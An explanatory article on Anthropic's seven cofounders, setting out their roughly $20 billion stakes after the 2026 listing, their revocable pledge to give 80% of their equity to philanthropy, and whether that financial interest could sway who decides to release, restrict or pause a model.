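# Anthropic's cofounders: their shares, their pledge to give most of them away, and their safety decisions

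## Anthropic, its seven cofounders and who makes its safety decisions

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, best known for its Claude models. Seven people founded it in 2021, a year after they left OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. The company went public in November 2026, and its shares trade on the Nasdaq exchange. Each of the seven holds more than 240 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the offering price, and has promised to give 80% of that holding to philanthropy (the pledge). Some of the seven decide when a model is safe enough to release. Holding a model back can cost the company money, which raises the question of whether the pledge changes how they decide.

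Dario Amodei is the chief executive and a director. His sister Daniela Amodei is president and chairs the board. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists the other five cofounders as Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah, citing the company's prospectus (the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public). Brown is chief compute officer and Olah leads key research, according to a Reuters report published as The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Kaplan is chief science officer. Clark and McCandlish have no title on the cover of the prospectus, which gives titles only for the two Amodeis. All seven cofounders are members of Founder LLC, their joint company.

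Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that people often call an eighth person, Benjamin Mann, a cofounder. He has worked there since January 2021, but the company counts seven cofounders, and Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* pointed out that he is not a member of Founder LLC.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. Directors of an ordinary company work, broadly speaking, for the financial benefit of its stockholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance that benefit against the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct and against a public purpose written into its charter. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a late draft of the prospectus, gives this purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The duty does not specify how much weight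 each consideration gets, so a board could meet it by delaying a model at great cost to stockholders, and quite possibly also by releasing the same model on schedule. Anthropic warned investors that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests and lower the value of their shares, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times.

### What a share is and how it gets a price

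A share in a company normally carries a claim on the company's value (part of any profits it pays out, and of the proceeds if the whole company is sold) and a vote on matters such as the election of directors. Anthropic separates the two more than most companies do. Its ordinary shares, Class A, carry the claim and one vote each. Class N shares, which mostly belong to business partners, carry the claim and almost no vote. Three other classes carry votes but no claim on the company's value. One of them consists of a single Class F share, through which Founder LLC casts 50.1% of general stockholder votes.

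A company's valuation is its share price multiplied by its number of shares. A private company has no market price, so investors negotiate a price for new shares when it raises money, and that price is then applied to the existing shares too. In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion "including the investment", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). This is called a post-money valuation. The investors had therefore valued the existing business at $900 billion, and their $65 billion bought a little under 7% of the enlarged company.

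Anthropic's valuation stays the same between funding rounds. When Big Technology (2025) profiled Dario Amodei, the valuation was still $61 billion, although the company's annualised recurring revenue had grown from $1.4 billion in March of that year to nearly $4.5 billion in July.

A stock's market price is the price of its most recent trade. Before trading starts, banks known as underwriters gauge demand and sell a first block of shares at a fixed price. On 17 November 2026 the estimate for Anthropic was between $70 and $78 a share; a day later Anthropic (2026) announced a price of $83 and a larger number of shares. On 19 November the shares opened as high as $111.50 and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offering price, according to Ekonomist's *Dev halka arzın ardından gözler yapay zeka şirketinin hisselerinde* (2026), a Turkish report on the first day of trading. Public trading matters for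 safety decisions because investors' opinion of a delayed model can now affect Anthropic's valuation the same afternoon. While the company was private, that opinion would have reached the valuation months later, at the next funding round, mixed with everything else that had happened.

Dilution is the shrinking of an existing owner's percentage when a company issues new shares. Suppose a founder has 10 of a company's 100 shares, each worth $1, and the company sells 25 new ones at $1 each. The founder now has 10 of 125 shares, or 8%, down from 10%. The stake is still worth $10, because the company has $25 more in the bank. Dilution costs an owner money only if the company sells the new shares for less than they are worth. Sales of existing shares don't dilute anyone. Anthropic's offering closed at a total of 1,127 million shares (Anthropic, 2026). The company issued about 1,103 million of them,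 and existing holders sold the other 24 million or so.

The offering raised about $91.6 billion for Anthropic before costs. At half the share price, the company would have had to issue twice as many shares to raise that much, and it needs a great deal of money for computing power. So even a cofounder who intended to keep nothing would have a reason to want a high share price.

### Who decides when to release, restrict or pause a model

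A safety decision is a choice to release, restrict, delay or pause a model, or to change the company's own safety rules. Anthropic's rules are in a voluntary document that it first published in 2023 and has revised many times. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July.

Anthropic's safety decisions centre on a Risk Report, which the company has committed to publishing every three to six months. Internal specialists draft the report, assessing what the models can do, what could go wrong and how well the safeguards work. Colleagues, and usually some trusted outsiders, criticise it. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, a staff member whose job is to carry out the policy, then make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans for development or deployment that follow from it. The board and the Long-Term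 Benefit Trust, a body of independent trustees, receive the report and the decision afterwards.

Anthropic releases new models more often than it publishes Risk Reports. It promises to publish a separate analysis of any publicly released model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. The responsible scaling officer's standing duties include approving individual development and deployment decisions, checking major contracts against the policy and making judgement calls about what the policy means. Kaplan became the officer when the company revised its policy in October 2024, AI Productivity reported. If he still has the post, both people with the final say under the policy are cofounders who each hold about $20 billion in Anthropic shares.

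The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer need the approval of the board and the Trust for a Risk Report in one case, when marginal risk analysis plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead. This is Anthropic's term for arguing that a risk is acceptable partly because other developers already impose similar risks, so its own model adds little. Requiring further approval is sensible here, since commercial pressure would also lead Anthropic to make this argument. But somebody has to judge whether the argument played a major role, and that presumably falls first to the responsible scaling officer, who interprets the policy.

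The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer propose changes to the policy itself, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Trust, which therefore cannot veto them.

The Trust can, however, elect and remove four of the board's seven directors through its own class of stock. The Amodeis and a third director, whom the company had not yet named when Reuters saw the filing in September, answer to the other stockholders. Since the board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, who makes the safety decisions, the trustees could in principle change who makes them by replacing directors. This power is strong but too slow to be of much use on the day of a disputed release. It may also be less secure than it looks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the cofounders and employees together can overrule the Trust. In April 2026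 the Trust gained some powers closer to the decisions themselves. It can now ask for an outside review of a Risk Report, it must approve the choice of reviewer, and the company must brief it regularly, according to Anthropic's log of policy versions (2026).

The board also has a safety and risk committee. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to a Reuters report that KSL carried. The Responsible Scaling Policy gives this committee no role. Where the policy requires approval, the full board must give it.

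Anthropic's decision-makers have a lot of discretion over when to pause. The company commits to delay in only two situations, both involving what it calls highly capable models, roughly those that could do the work of its entire research staff at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress. If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own precautions match theirs. In other cases, Anthropic says it is free to pause whenever it sees fit and would "strongly consider" doing so, and there is no reason to think this insincere. But a discretionary pause depends on someone's judgement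 of how bad a risk is, and a financial interest can influence that judgement.

### The pull of valuation

A conflict of interest exists when someone who has a duty to judge a matter on certain grounds also stands to gain or lose by the outcome. It does not imply that the person has judged badly or will do so. Anthropic requires that the outside organisations reviewing its Risk Reports have no financial interest in the company, and the same applies to the individual reviewers and everyone above them in the reporting line. It also describes the Trust's members as "financially disinterested". No such rule covers the chief executive or the responsible scaling officer, and it is hard to see how one could at a company run by its founders.

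An invented example shows the conflict. A listed company plans to release a new model in March, and its shares trade at $100. In late February a tester finds that users can talk the model into helping with biological weapons, despite its safeguard, in about one attempt in fifty. A proper repair will take two months, so the chief executive, who owns ten million shares, announces a delay. A competitor launches in April, the share price drops to $88, and she loses $120 million on paper. The repaired model comes out in May, and the share price may or may not recover.

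The pull of valuation is the influence that a possible rise or fall in the company's market value has on a decision-maker's judgement. In the example, it affects her in late February, before any price has moved, while she is deciding whether one attempt in fifty is bad enough to delay the release. It would affect her in the same way if she released on time and the price never fell.

The pull can also favour caution, since a serious accident might cost stockholders far more than two lost months. And a delay does not always lower the share price. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would put off training its next model by at least six weeks, as Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The shares were up 8% at $99 around then, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026), citing the Financial Times. One price movement is weak evidence of what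 caused it. Still, the pull depends on what the decision-maker expects the market to do.

A cofounder's shares could influence her decision to release a faulty model in two ways. She might believe the fault is dangerous, work out how much money a delay would cost her, and release the model anyway. Or, biased without noticing it, she might look at the test results and sincerely conclude that one failure in fifty is tolerable, that the tester's prompts were far-fetched, and that a partial repair will do until the summer. Without shares, she would have concluded from the same results that the model had to wait. An outsider reading her memo might be unable to tell which had happened, and in the second case she could not tell either. Once she has promised to give away most of her shares, she has less money to consider if she is calculating, but a bias she has not noticed may not shrink in proportion,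 or at all.

The pledge might weaken the pull, since a cofounder who keeps one share in five personally gains only a fifth as much from any rise in the price. It might instead leave the pull unchanged, either because a fifth of $20 billion is still around $4 billion, more than anyone could easily spend, or because the pull came mostly from something the pledge does not affect, such as the company's need to raise money on good terms or a founder's pride in what they have built. Or it might redirect the pull. The pledged shares also gain value as the price rises, so a cofounder who cares about the causes the gift will fund has a reason to want a higher price, and may feel much less need to guard against that wish than against a wish for personal wealth. More than one of these effects could apply to the same founder, who might care less about their own fortune and more about the size of the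 gift.

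## What each cofounder owns and how its value rose

Each cofounder's stake was worth about $20 billion at the offering price of $83, and most of that value was gained within the past year. Forbes first counted Dario Amodei as a billionaire in January 2025, with an estimated $1.2 billion, according to IBTimes Australia's *Dario Amodei Net Worth*.

### Seven nearly equal stakes

All seven cofounders sold shares in the offering, so the prospectus had to list each one's holding. The counts below, which Financial Express took from the prospectus, are as of 30 September 2026, before each cofounder sold 3,378,378 shares.

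| Cofounder | Shares before the offering | Shares after | Value after, at $83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | 240,637,980 | 237,259,602 | $19.7 billion |
| Daniela Amodei | 241,408,940 | 238,030,562 | $19.8 billion |
| Tom Brown | 244,173,040 | 240,794,662 | $20.0 billion |
| Jack Clark | 242,271,840 | 238,893,462 | $19.8 billion |
| Jared Kaplan | 242,351,170 | 238,972,792 | $19.8 billion |
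| Sam McCandlish | 243,383,850 | 240,005,472 | $19.9 billion |
| Christopher Olah | 242,882,420 | 239,504,042 | $19.9 billion |

Some October articles, including *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026), show McCandlish well behind the others, with 231.8 million shares. That number came from the first public draft of Anthropic's prospectus, and the later version has 243.4 million. The ownership table omits Benjamin Mann, whom the company does not count as a cofounder, so the size of his stake is unknown.

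Besides ordinary shares, each total includes 2,185,400 stock options, which are rights to buy a share at a fixed price, and 639,500 restricted stock units, which are promises of a share once the holder has met certain conditions. Daniela Amodei's total also includes about 264,500 options and units that belong to her husband. An option is worth less than a share because its holder still has to pay the fixed price, which the ownership table doesn't list. Even if every option turned out to be worthless, a founder's stake would shrink by only $181 million, or less than 1%.

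Press reports give two different sizes for Dario Amodei's holding. He still has an economic interest in 237,259,602 shares, worth $19.69 billion at $83 each. He also has irrevocable proxies to vote another 4,621,120 shares, worth about $384 million, that sit in donor-advised funds. These are accounts at a charity where a donor gives money or shares away for good and afterwards recommends grants. He no longer owns those shares, but disclosure rules also count shares that a person can vote, so the prospectus gives him a larger total of 241,880,722 after the offering. That total is worth $20.08 billion, and Reuters probably used it when it reported a stake of $20.07 billion. The chief executive's stake is the smallest of the seven cofounders', though it would be the largest if it included the shares in the donor-advised funds.

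*Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026) quotes a pay consultant, Robin Ferracone, who called the arrangement unusual and said that founders' pay normally diverges as it becomes more closely linked to their positions. Dario Amodei said on John Collison's podcast, Cheeky Pint, in August 2025 that the equal split was his own decision. He said nearly everyone had told him that having seven cofounders would be a disaster, and that there was "even more negativity" about giving them all the same equity. He talked more about why it had worked than about why he chose it. Some of the seven had known each other or worked together for years, which he thought kept them "on the same page". He also said that seven people who carried the company's values could pass them on to a much larger staff. Anthropic has kept to the principle, and states in its prospectus that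 each cofounder receives equal compensation.

Because the cofounders hold equal stakes, the chief executive stands to gain or lose no more money from a release than a cofounder who objects to it on safety grounds. This removes one possible source of conflict, but it also means that none of the seven can act as a financially neutral check on the others.

Anthropic's outside directors own far less than the cofounders. Narasimhan and Liddell, who make up the board's safety and risk committee, held 176,050 shares (about $14.6 million at the offering price) and 9,410 shares (about $780,000). Liddell and his wife had also expressed interest in buying up to $3 million more. Each cofounder has over a thousand times as much at stake as either committee member.

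### Three percentages for the same holding

Press reports have put Dario Amodei's share of Anthropic at 3.2%, 1.3% and about 2%. These figures measure roughly the same holding against different totals.

The 3.2% is his share of Class A stock alone, which totals about 7.4 billion shares. His share was 3.6% before the offering. Because the 3.2% leaves out Class N stock, it overstates his share of the whole company. The seven cofounders' combined stake of about 22% is also a share of Class A only.

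The 1.3% is his share of the whole company on a "fully diluted" basis, which counts existing shares plus all those Anthropic may still issue to staff. *Anthropic IPO Prices At $83, Raises A Record $107 Billion* (2026), a market blog post on Freedom Bunker, puts the existing shares at about 13.2 billion after the offering. Adding 1.77 billion employee options, 1.07 billion restricted stock units and 2.05 billion shares reserved for future grants brings the total to 18.1 billion, and his 237 million shares are 1.3% of that. All seven founders together have about 9%. The blog is not an ideal source, but its count of existing shares fits a later Reuters report, published by CNA as *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. That report gave a market value of roughly $1.63 trillion at a price of $122.18, which implies 13.3 billion shares.

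The figure of about 2% came from a person close to the company, who gave it to The Information before the ownership table was public, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. It was probably his share of the stock that existed at the time. Without the shares that Anthropic issued in the offering and in a private sale of Class N shares alongside it, there are about 11.9 billion shares, and his 240.6 million are 2% of that. He has 1.8% of the stock that exists now.

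Mixing up these percentages produces large errors. Anthropic's valuation at the offering was about $1.5 trillion counting fully diluted shares and about $1.1 trillion counting only existing shares. His stake is 1.3% of the first and 1.8% of the second, and both come to about $19.7 billion. Multiplying $1.5 trillion by 3.2% would give $48 billion, more than twice what he has.

### From $61.5 billion to $1.5 trillion

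Anthropic's valuation rose about 24-fold between March 2025 and the offering. The company did not publish its founders' holdings until October 2026, so every earlier figure for a founder's stake is an estimate. The Forbes figures cover each founder's whole fortune, nearly all of which was Anthropic stock.

| Date | Valuation | Value of one founder's stake | Stake as share of valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
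| March 2025 | $61.5 billion | $1.2 billion (Forbes estimate, January 2025) | 2.0% |
| September 2025 | $183 billion | $3.7 billion (Forbes estimate, in press reports of January 2026) | 2.0% |
| February 2026 | $380 billion | $7 billion (Forbes estimate, still listed in May 2026) | 1.8% |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | $8 billion (Bloomberg estimate, May) or $15.5 billion (Forbes estimate, July) | 0.8% or 1.6% |
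| November 2026 | about $1.5 trillion | $19.7 billion (Dario Amodei's shares at the offering price) | 1.3% |

Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic's Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025) gives the two valuations for 2025. A Brazilian report, Exame's *Ele cofundou a dona do Claude e tem só 1,6% da empresa* (2026), gives those for February and May 2026 and the Forbes estimate of July.

The $3.7 billion estimate of each cofounder's stake was probably out of date when newspapers printed it in January 2026, the month the cofounders announced their pledge. It is 2% of a $183 billion valuation, but Anthropic's valuation had already reached $350 billion in November 2025, after deals with Nvidia and Microsoft. So the cofounders may have been promising to give away about twice as much as readers were told, and the value of each stake has since grown several times more.

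The two estimates for May 2026 differ by nearly a factor of two. Financial Express' *$965bn valuation fuels $8bn net worth* reported that Bloomberg assumed each founder owned less than 1% of the company. Forbes assumed a little over 1.6%. The prospectus later made it possible to check both estimates. Investors in the May round paid about $589 for each preferred share. Anthropic split its ordinary shares ten for one on 17 September, so each preferred share now converts into ten ordinary shares, which makes the May price $58.90 per ordinary share. Lichtenberg multiplied this price by the share counts and got $14.2 billion for Dario Amodei. By that measure, Forbes was about 9% too high and Bloomberg more than 40% too low. The $14.2 billion is itself only a rough value, because preferred shares come with rights that a founder's ordinary shares lack.

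The increase from $58.90 to $83 was 41% in about six months. Over the same period, each founder's share of the fully diluted company fell from about 1.4% to 1.3% because Anthropic issued new stock, but each stake still gained more than $5 billion.

The Next Web described 2% as one of the smallest holdings of any founder and chief executive to take a company public in recent decades. The stake is still worth a lot of money, though less than that of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and cofounder. Brockman testified that his stake was worth nearly $30 billion, Exame reported. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has no direct stake in the company.

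### The sale, the lock-up and pay

Each cofounder sold 3,378,378 shares, 1.4% of their holding, for about $280 million before tax. That share count equals $250 million divided by $74, the midpoint of the price range that Anthropic first gave investors. The founders seem to have planned to raise $250 million each, and the higher final price brought each of them about $30 million more.

Sarah Fraser criticized the sale in Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026) because the founders sold before the public could trade, at a price that excitement had already raised, while anyone who bought in the first trade at $111.50 had lost 27% by 24 November. But the founders got the same $83 a share that Anthropic got for its own new shares, and they would each have received $328 million at the first day's closing price. The sale left them less dependent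 on the stock. Bloomberg estimated that Dario Amodei had about $175 million in cash after the listing, according to IBTimes Australia, so he would be rich for life even if Anthropic's shares became worthless.

The founders can't sell much more for now because of a lock-up, an agreement by insiders not to sell or transfer their shares for a set period after a listing. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, the cofounders' shares stay locked until the second full trading day after Anthropic publishes its results for the third quarter of 2027, or until the 365th day after the date of the prospectus if that comes first, which means mid-November 2027 at the latest. They may transfer up to 29% earlier, after the results for the first quarter of 2027 or on the 180th day, in mid-May. For one founder, that is roughly 69 million shares, worth $5.7 billion at the offering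 price. The terms are looser for employees and non-founder directors, who could sell up to 10% of their locked shares from the first day, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* (2026).

The lock-up probably gives the founders less financial reason to worry about short-term falls in the share price. They cannot sell until the first shares are released, so a fall before then matters only if it lasts. In the invented example of the faulty model, the chief executive lost $120 million on paper when a competitor launched first. If she could not have sold until after the repaired model came out, a temporary dip would have cost her nothing. The financial pull to avoid a short-term fall may grow stronger as the first sale date approaches. Anthropic has put off training its next model until January, and could be close to deciding whether to release it around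 the time the first shares can be sold.

The founders' salaries are tiny next to the value of their stakes. Each of the Amodeis earned a salary of $654,167 in 2025, which rose to $1.4 million a year in July 2026. A one-cent change in the share price changes the value of a founder's stake by about $2.4 million, more than a year's salary. Including stock, options and other benefits, Dario Amodei's pay for 2025 was $18 million and his sister's was $16.4 million, according to a Reuters report published by Mint, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei made $18 million in 2025* (2026). The filing doesn't list pay for the other five because Anthropic doesn't class them as executive officers, but Gerut inferred from their identical options and units that they had received the same awards.

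Anthropic has granted the Amodeis more equity. Each received about 1.4 million options and 2.4 million restricted stock units in February 2026, and another 537,000 units in July. The units turn into shares quarterly over several years if the two stay at the company. All of this would be worth at most $360 million at the offering price, which might persuade an executive who owned nothing else to stay but can hardly matter much to someone with $20 billion.

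### The share price since the listing

| Date (2026) | Share price | Dario Amodei's 237.3 million shares |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November, offering price | $83.00 | $19.7 billion |
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 | $26.5 billion |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | $23.1 billion |
| 24 November, close | $81.91 | $19.4 billion |
| 25 November, lowest price | $73.85 | $17.5 billion |
| 27 November, close | $91.88 | $21.8 billion |
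| 30 November, close | $106.45 | $25.3 billion |
| 1 December, close | $110.76 | $26.3 billion |
| 3 December, record during trading | $122.18 | $29.0 billion |

The first-day prices are from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026), the close on 24 November is from Novaknown, and the low and the record are from CNA. A German stock commentary, *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), gives the closing prices for 27 and 30 November, and finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Has Risen 4 Days in a Row* (2026) gives the 1 December close.

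Dario Amodei's stake rose by about $11.5 billion between 25 November and 3 December. Much of the movement in these two weeks had little to do with anything he or his cofounders decided. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reported that the shares debuted on a day when American stock indexes hit seven-month lows. The shares fell another 9.1% the next day in a wider sell-off of technology stocks. With swings this large, a founder would struggle to work out afterwards how much a single safety decision had cost, and could not have predicted it confidently beforehand.

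On 30 November, when Dario Amodei announced a six-week delay to the next model, the shares closed up 15.9%, adding about $3.5 billion to his stake. According to the German commentary, investors were also reacting to reports of a coming Anthropic announcement about encryption and to speculation that November's revenue had beaten expectations. The index provider MSCI was adding the stock to its global indices at that day's close, so funds that track those indices had to buy it. The delay meant a later start to training but took no existing product off sale, so investors had less to fear from it than from the withdrawal of a model that customers were already paying for.

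## What the 80% pledge promises and how firmly it binds

Any of the seven cofounders could legally abandon the pledge at any time. Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that the promises are "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Canelakes (2026) adds in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the cofounders have not decided when they will give or who will get the money. But some of them were thinking about how to give money away long before they had much of it, and Dario Amodei made his first promise as a student.

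### From a tenth of income to most of a fortune

In November 2009, 23 people met in Oxford and promised to give 10% of their income, for as long as they worked, to organisations fighting extreme poverty in developing countries. Toby Ord and Will MacAskill, who led the effort, called the group Giving What We Can. According to Takvim's *Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu* (2026), a Turkish newspaper's history of the movement, Ord promised to give away everything he earned above £20,000 a year, which he expected to total about £1 million over his career. The group now has roughly 12,000 members. It gave rise to effective altruism, a movement whose followers use evidence to find where donations will do the most good.

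Amodei joined in 2010 as the 43rd member. That year he publicly explained how he had allocated a $10,000 donation to VillageReach, which works to improve access to vaccines, according to the Argentine news site Infobae. Tom Brown and Jack Clark signed later. Infobae also cites a Wall Street Journal analysis that found at least 50 current and former Anthropic employees among the signatories.

In 2014, Giving What We Can broadened its pledge from fighting poverty in developing countries to supporting anything that improves the lives of others. Members can therefore keep the pledge by funding animal welfare or work to prevent disasters caused by technology, the cause many early Anthropic employees cared about most.

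A pledge to give a tenth of income takes only a small part of a fortune held in shares, because a rise in share price is not income until the owner sells. A tenth of Amodei's 2025 salary is about $65,000. If he counts the proceeds of his sale at the listing as income, he owes about $28 million more. The 80% pledge covers about $15.8 billion of his shares, valued at the offering price.

It is unclear when the cofounders first agreed on 80%. In an online discussion among effective altruists, one participant wrote that some of the founders had promised 80% of their equity. Another replied that all of them had, and thought this might not have been public before January 2026. Dario Amodei announced the pledge that month in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay about the risks of AI.

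In the essay, Amodei worried about "a level of wealth concentration that will break society" (quoted in Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth*). He pointed out that Elon Musk's fortune of nearly $700 billion was already larger than John D. Rockefeller's at the height of the Gilded Age, and that AI had yet to have most of its economic effect. He thought rich people had an obligation to help, and found it sad that many of them, especially in the technology industry, had come to see philanthropy as fraudulent or useless.

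Amodei presented the pledge as a remedy for inequality, not as protection for Anthropic's safety decisions. A pledge designed to protect those decisions would probably have had quite different terms. It might have required the founders to transfer their shares by a fixed date, or had an independent trustee sell them early and diversify the proceeds. The actual pledge may still affect how a founder judges a risky release, but only as a side effect.

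### Wealth or equity

Anthropic repeated the pledge in the prospectus it published on 26 October 2026. The seven cofounders have each promised to "dedicate 80% of their personal equity in Anthropic to philanthropic causes" (quoted in Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). In January, Amodei had described the pledge as 80% of their wealth.

| | Giving What We Can promise | Amodei's essay, January 2026 | Prospectus, October 2026 |
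|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | At least 10% of income | 80% of the cofounders' wealth | 80% of their personal equity in Anthropic |
| Timing | Throughout working life | No date | Undecided |
| Recipients | Originally the fight against extreme poverty; since 2014 anything that improves the lives of others | None named | "Philanthropic causes", none named |
| Vehicle | Left to the member | Not specified | Charities, private foundations, donor-advised funds or others |
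| Legal force | None | None | None |

The change from wealth to equity makes little difference for now, because nearly everything the cofounders own is Anthropic stock. If Bloomberg's estimate of $175 million in cash is right, Dario Amodei would have to give about $140 million more to meet the January wording, less than 1% of the total.

The difference could grow, because a cofounder who sells shares turns equity into other wealth. Suppose she sells the 20% she may keep, invests the $4 billion she receives elsewhere and has $12 billion fifteen years later. A pledge of 80% of her wealth would require her to give away most of that, but she pledged 80% of her Anthropic equity, so she could keep all of it.

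The October wording is easier for outsiders to check because shares can be counted, while wealth is an estimate that changes daily and includes private assets that nobody else can see. For Dario Amodei, 80% of his holding after the offering is about 190 million shares whatever the price, though their dollar value changes. Based on the Forbes estimates that newspapers printed in January, the seven cofounders had promised about $21 billion in total. By the offering, their promise was worth $112 billion, according to an Associated Press report carried by KSL, though nobody had promised a larger percentage.

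The one-sentence pledge leaves some details unclear. Anthropic's ownership table includes shares that founders hold through trusts, and it isn't obvious that shares in a family trust count as "personal" equity. The pledge also gives no date on which to count a founder's holding, and the Amodeis have received new stock grants in 2026. These amounts are small compared with the main stakes, so they will probably matter only if a founder is looking for a way to give less.

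The verb has changed too. Amodei wrote in January that the cofounders had pledged to donate, but the prospectus uses "dedicate". A donor who gives shares to a charity no longer owns them. But some rich people do their philanthropy through an ordinary company they own, as Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan did with the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative. Shares placed in such a company are arguably dedicated to philanthropy even though the donor still owns them and could change their mind. Sataua lists charities, private foundations, donor-advised funds and "other philanthropic vehicles" as ways for the Anthropic founders to keep their promise, and the last of these may well include a company of this kind. The change of verb might just be a lawyer's choice of word.

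The choice of recipients could also matter for safety. Takvim reported that the early staff hope to use their money to reduce the risk that AI poses to humanity's survival. Much of that money would presumably go to nonprofits that study AI safety, including some that criticise or test Anthropic's models. Anthropic bars anyone with a financial interest in the company from reviewing its Risk Reports. Would that exclude a nonprofit that expects a large gift of Anthropic shares from a cofounder? The founders could avoid the problem by selling the shares and giving cash, though a nonprofit may still be reluctant to offend a major donor.

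### What "revocable" means in practice

American courts sometimes enforce a promise to a charity, particularly when the charity has already spent money because it expected the gift. The cofounders have not named any charity, so no organisation can rely on the pledge or sue over it. Anthropic's description of the pledge as revocable makes a lawsuit harder still. Anthropic can be liable for misleading investors in its prospectus, so its lawyers had good reason to state that the pledge might not be fulfilled, and the blunt wording is weak evidence of what the cofounders intend.

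Because the pledge has no legal force, it could go unfulfilled even if a founder never changed their mind. If a founder died without writing the pledge into their will, the shares would pass to whoever the will named, or to relatives under state law if there was no will. A founder could also give away half of the promised shares by 2030, decide that was enough, and stop.

Giving shares to a donor-advised fund, by contrast, is irrevocable. A sponsoring charity becomes the legal owner, and the donor cannot get the shares back, even in a bankruptcy or after a change of mind. The donor can usually claim a tax deduction for that year and pays no tax on the rise in the shares' value. The sponsor has the final say on grants, but it nearly always follows the donor's recommendation, since donors would otherwise give elsewhere.

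The law does not require a donor-advised fund to pay out anything in a given year, as Canelakes noted, while a private foundation generally has to distribute about 5% of its assets every year. So a founder could move ten million Anthropic shares into a fund in 2027, take the deduction, and recommend no grants for a decade. The founder would have permanently given up the shares, but no charity would have received any money to spend. Sponsors often let donors pass the right to recommend grants to their children, so the wait can continue after the donor dies.

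In November 2026 Anthropic pledged $50 million to a donor-advised fund at the San Francisco Foundation, for nonprofits in the Bay Area. Canelakes reported that the first $500,000, or 1%, went to a food bank and three other local organisations. The rest is due by the end of 2027. The money is the company's, so it does not count towards the founders' pledge.

The cofounders also have good reasons to give slowly. Coefficient Giving, which Cari Tuna and the Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz set up, is among the largest funders of effective altruist causes. It has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, according to KSL. One Anthropic cofounder's pledged shares are worth about twice that, and the seven together have promised about 14 times as much. Kumar Garg, president of Renaissance Philanthropy, told the Associated Press that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". A founder who tried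 to give away $16 billion in two years would probably waste a lot of it. Spreading gifts over many years can also save tax, because the law limits each year's deduction to a share of the donor's income.

For safety decisions, whether a founder has given up the pledged shares matters more than whether a charity has received the money. Before the transfer, a founder deciding whether to release a model still owns all of those shares and could keep them. Afterward, the founder can no longer spend what the shares are worth, but might still care how much the fund that received them can give away.

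### What has moved so far

The only Anthropic shares already held by a charity that the prospectus links to a founder by name are the 4,621,120 in donor-advised funds that Dario Amodei votes by proxy. Financial Express' account of the ownership table names him as the funds' proxy holder but doesn't name the donor, so it doesn't establish that he gave the shares.

The share counts fit the idea that he gave the funds their shares, since his stake is the smallest of the seven without those shares and the largest with them. If all seven started with the same number, the other six must each have given away or sold between one and four million shares, which is plausible after five years.

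But the shares may have come from other people. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a programme for donating their equity, and the company works with providers of donor-advised funds. A company could ask such funds to give their votes to its chief executive so that outsiders don't control the donated shares. Financial Express mentions no proxies for the other six cofounders, which could mean that none of them has given shares to such a fund, or that Amodei votes all the donated shares. The evidence supports only the conclusion that he is the most likely donor of at least some of the shares.

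Even if all of those shares were his, they would be only 2.4% of the roughly 190 million he has promised to give. A $384 million gift is very large by ordinary standards, but it is about a fifth of the roughly $2 billion that his stake lost on its second day of trading.

After the listing, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on CNBC that at least one cofounder would donate within weeks to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for American children, KSL reported. He gave no name or amount in the remarks described by the Associated Press. Amodei's essay was about the concentration of wealth, so a gift to children's savings might fit its purpose, though few effective altruists would say that a dollar helps American children most. Ten days after the listing, Takvim stressed that no money from the pledge had yet been handed out.

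Ten days is too short to draw conclusions. Under the lock-up, each founder can transfer only about 69 million shares before the autumn of 2027, a little over a third of what each has promised.

The lock-up doesn't cover the cash from the offering, though, so each cofounder could give away part of their roughly $280 million today. The pledge doesn't require them to, because a founder who had 240 million shares may keep about 48 million, far more than the 3.4 million each sold.

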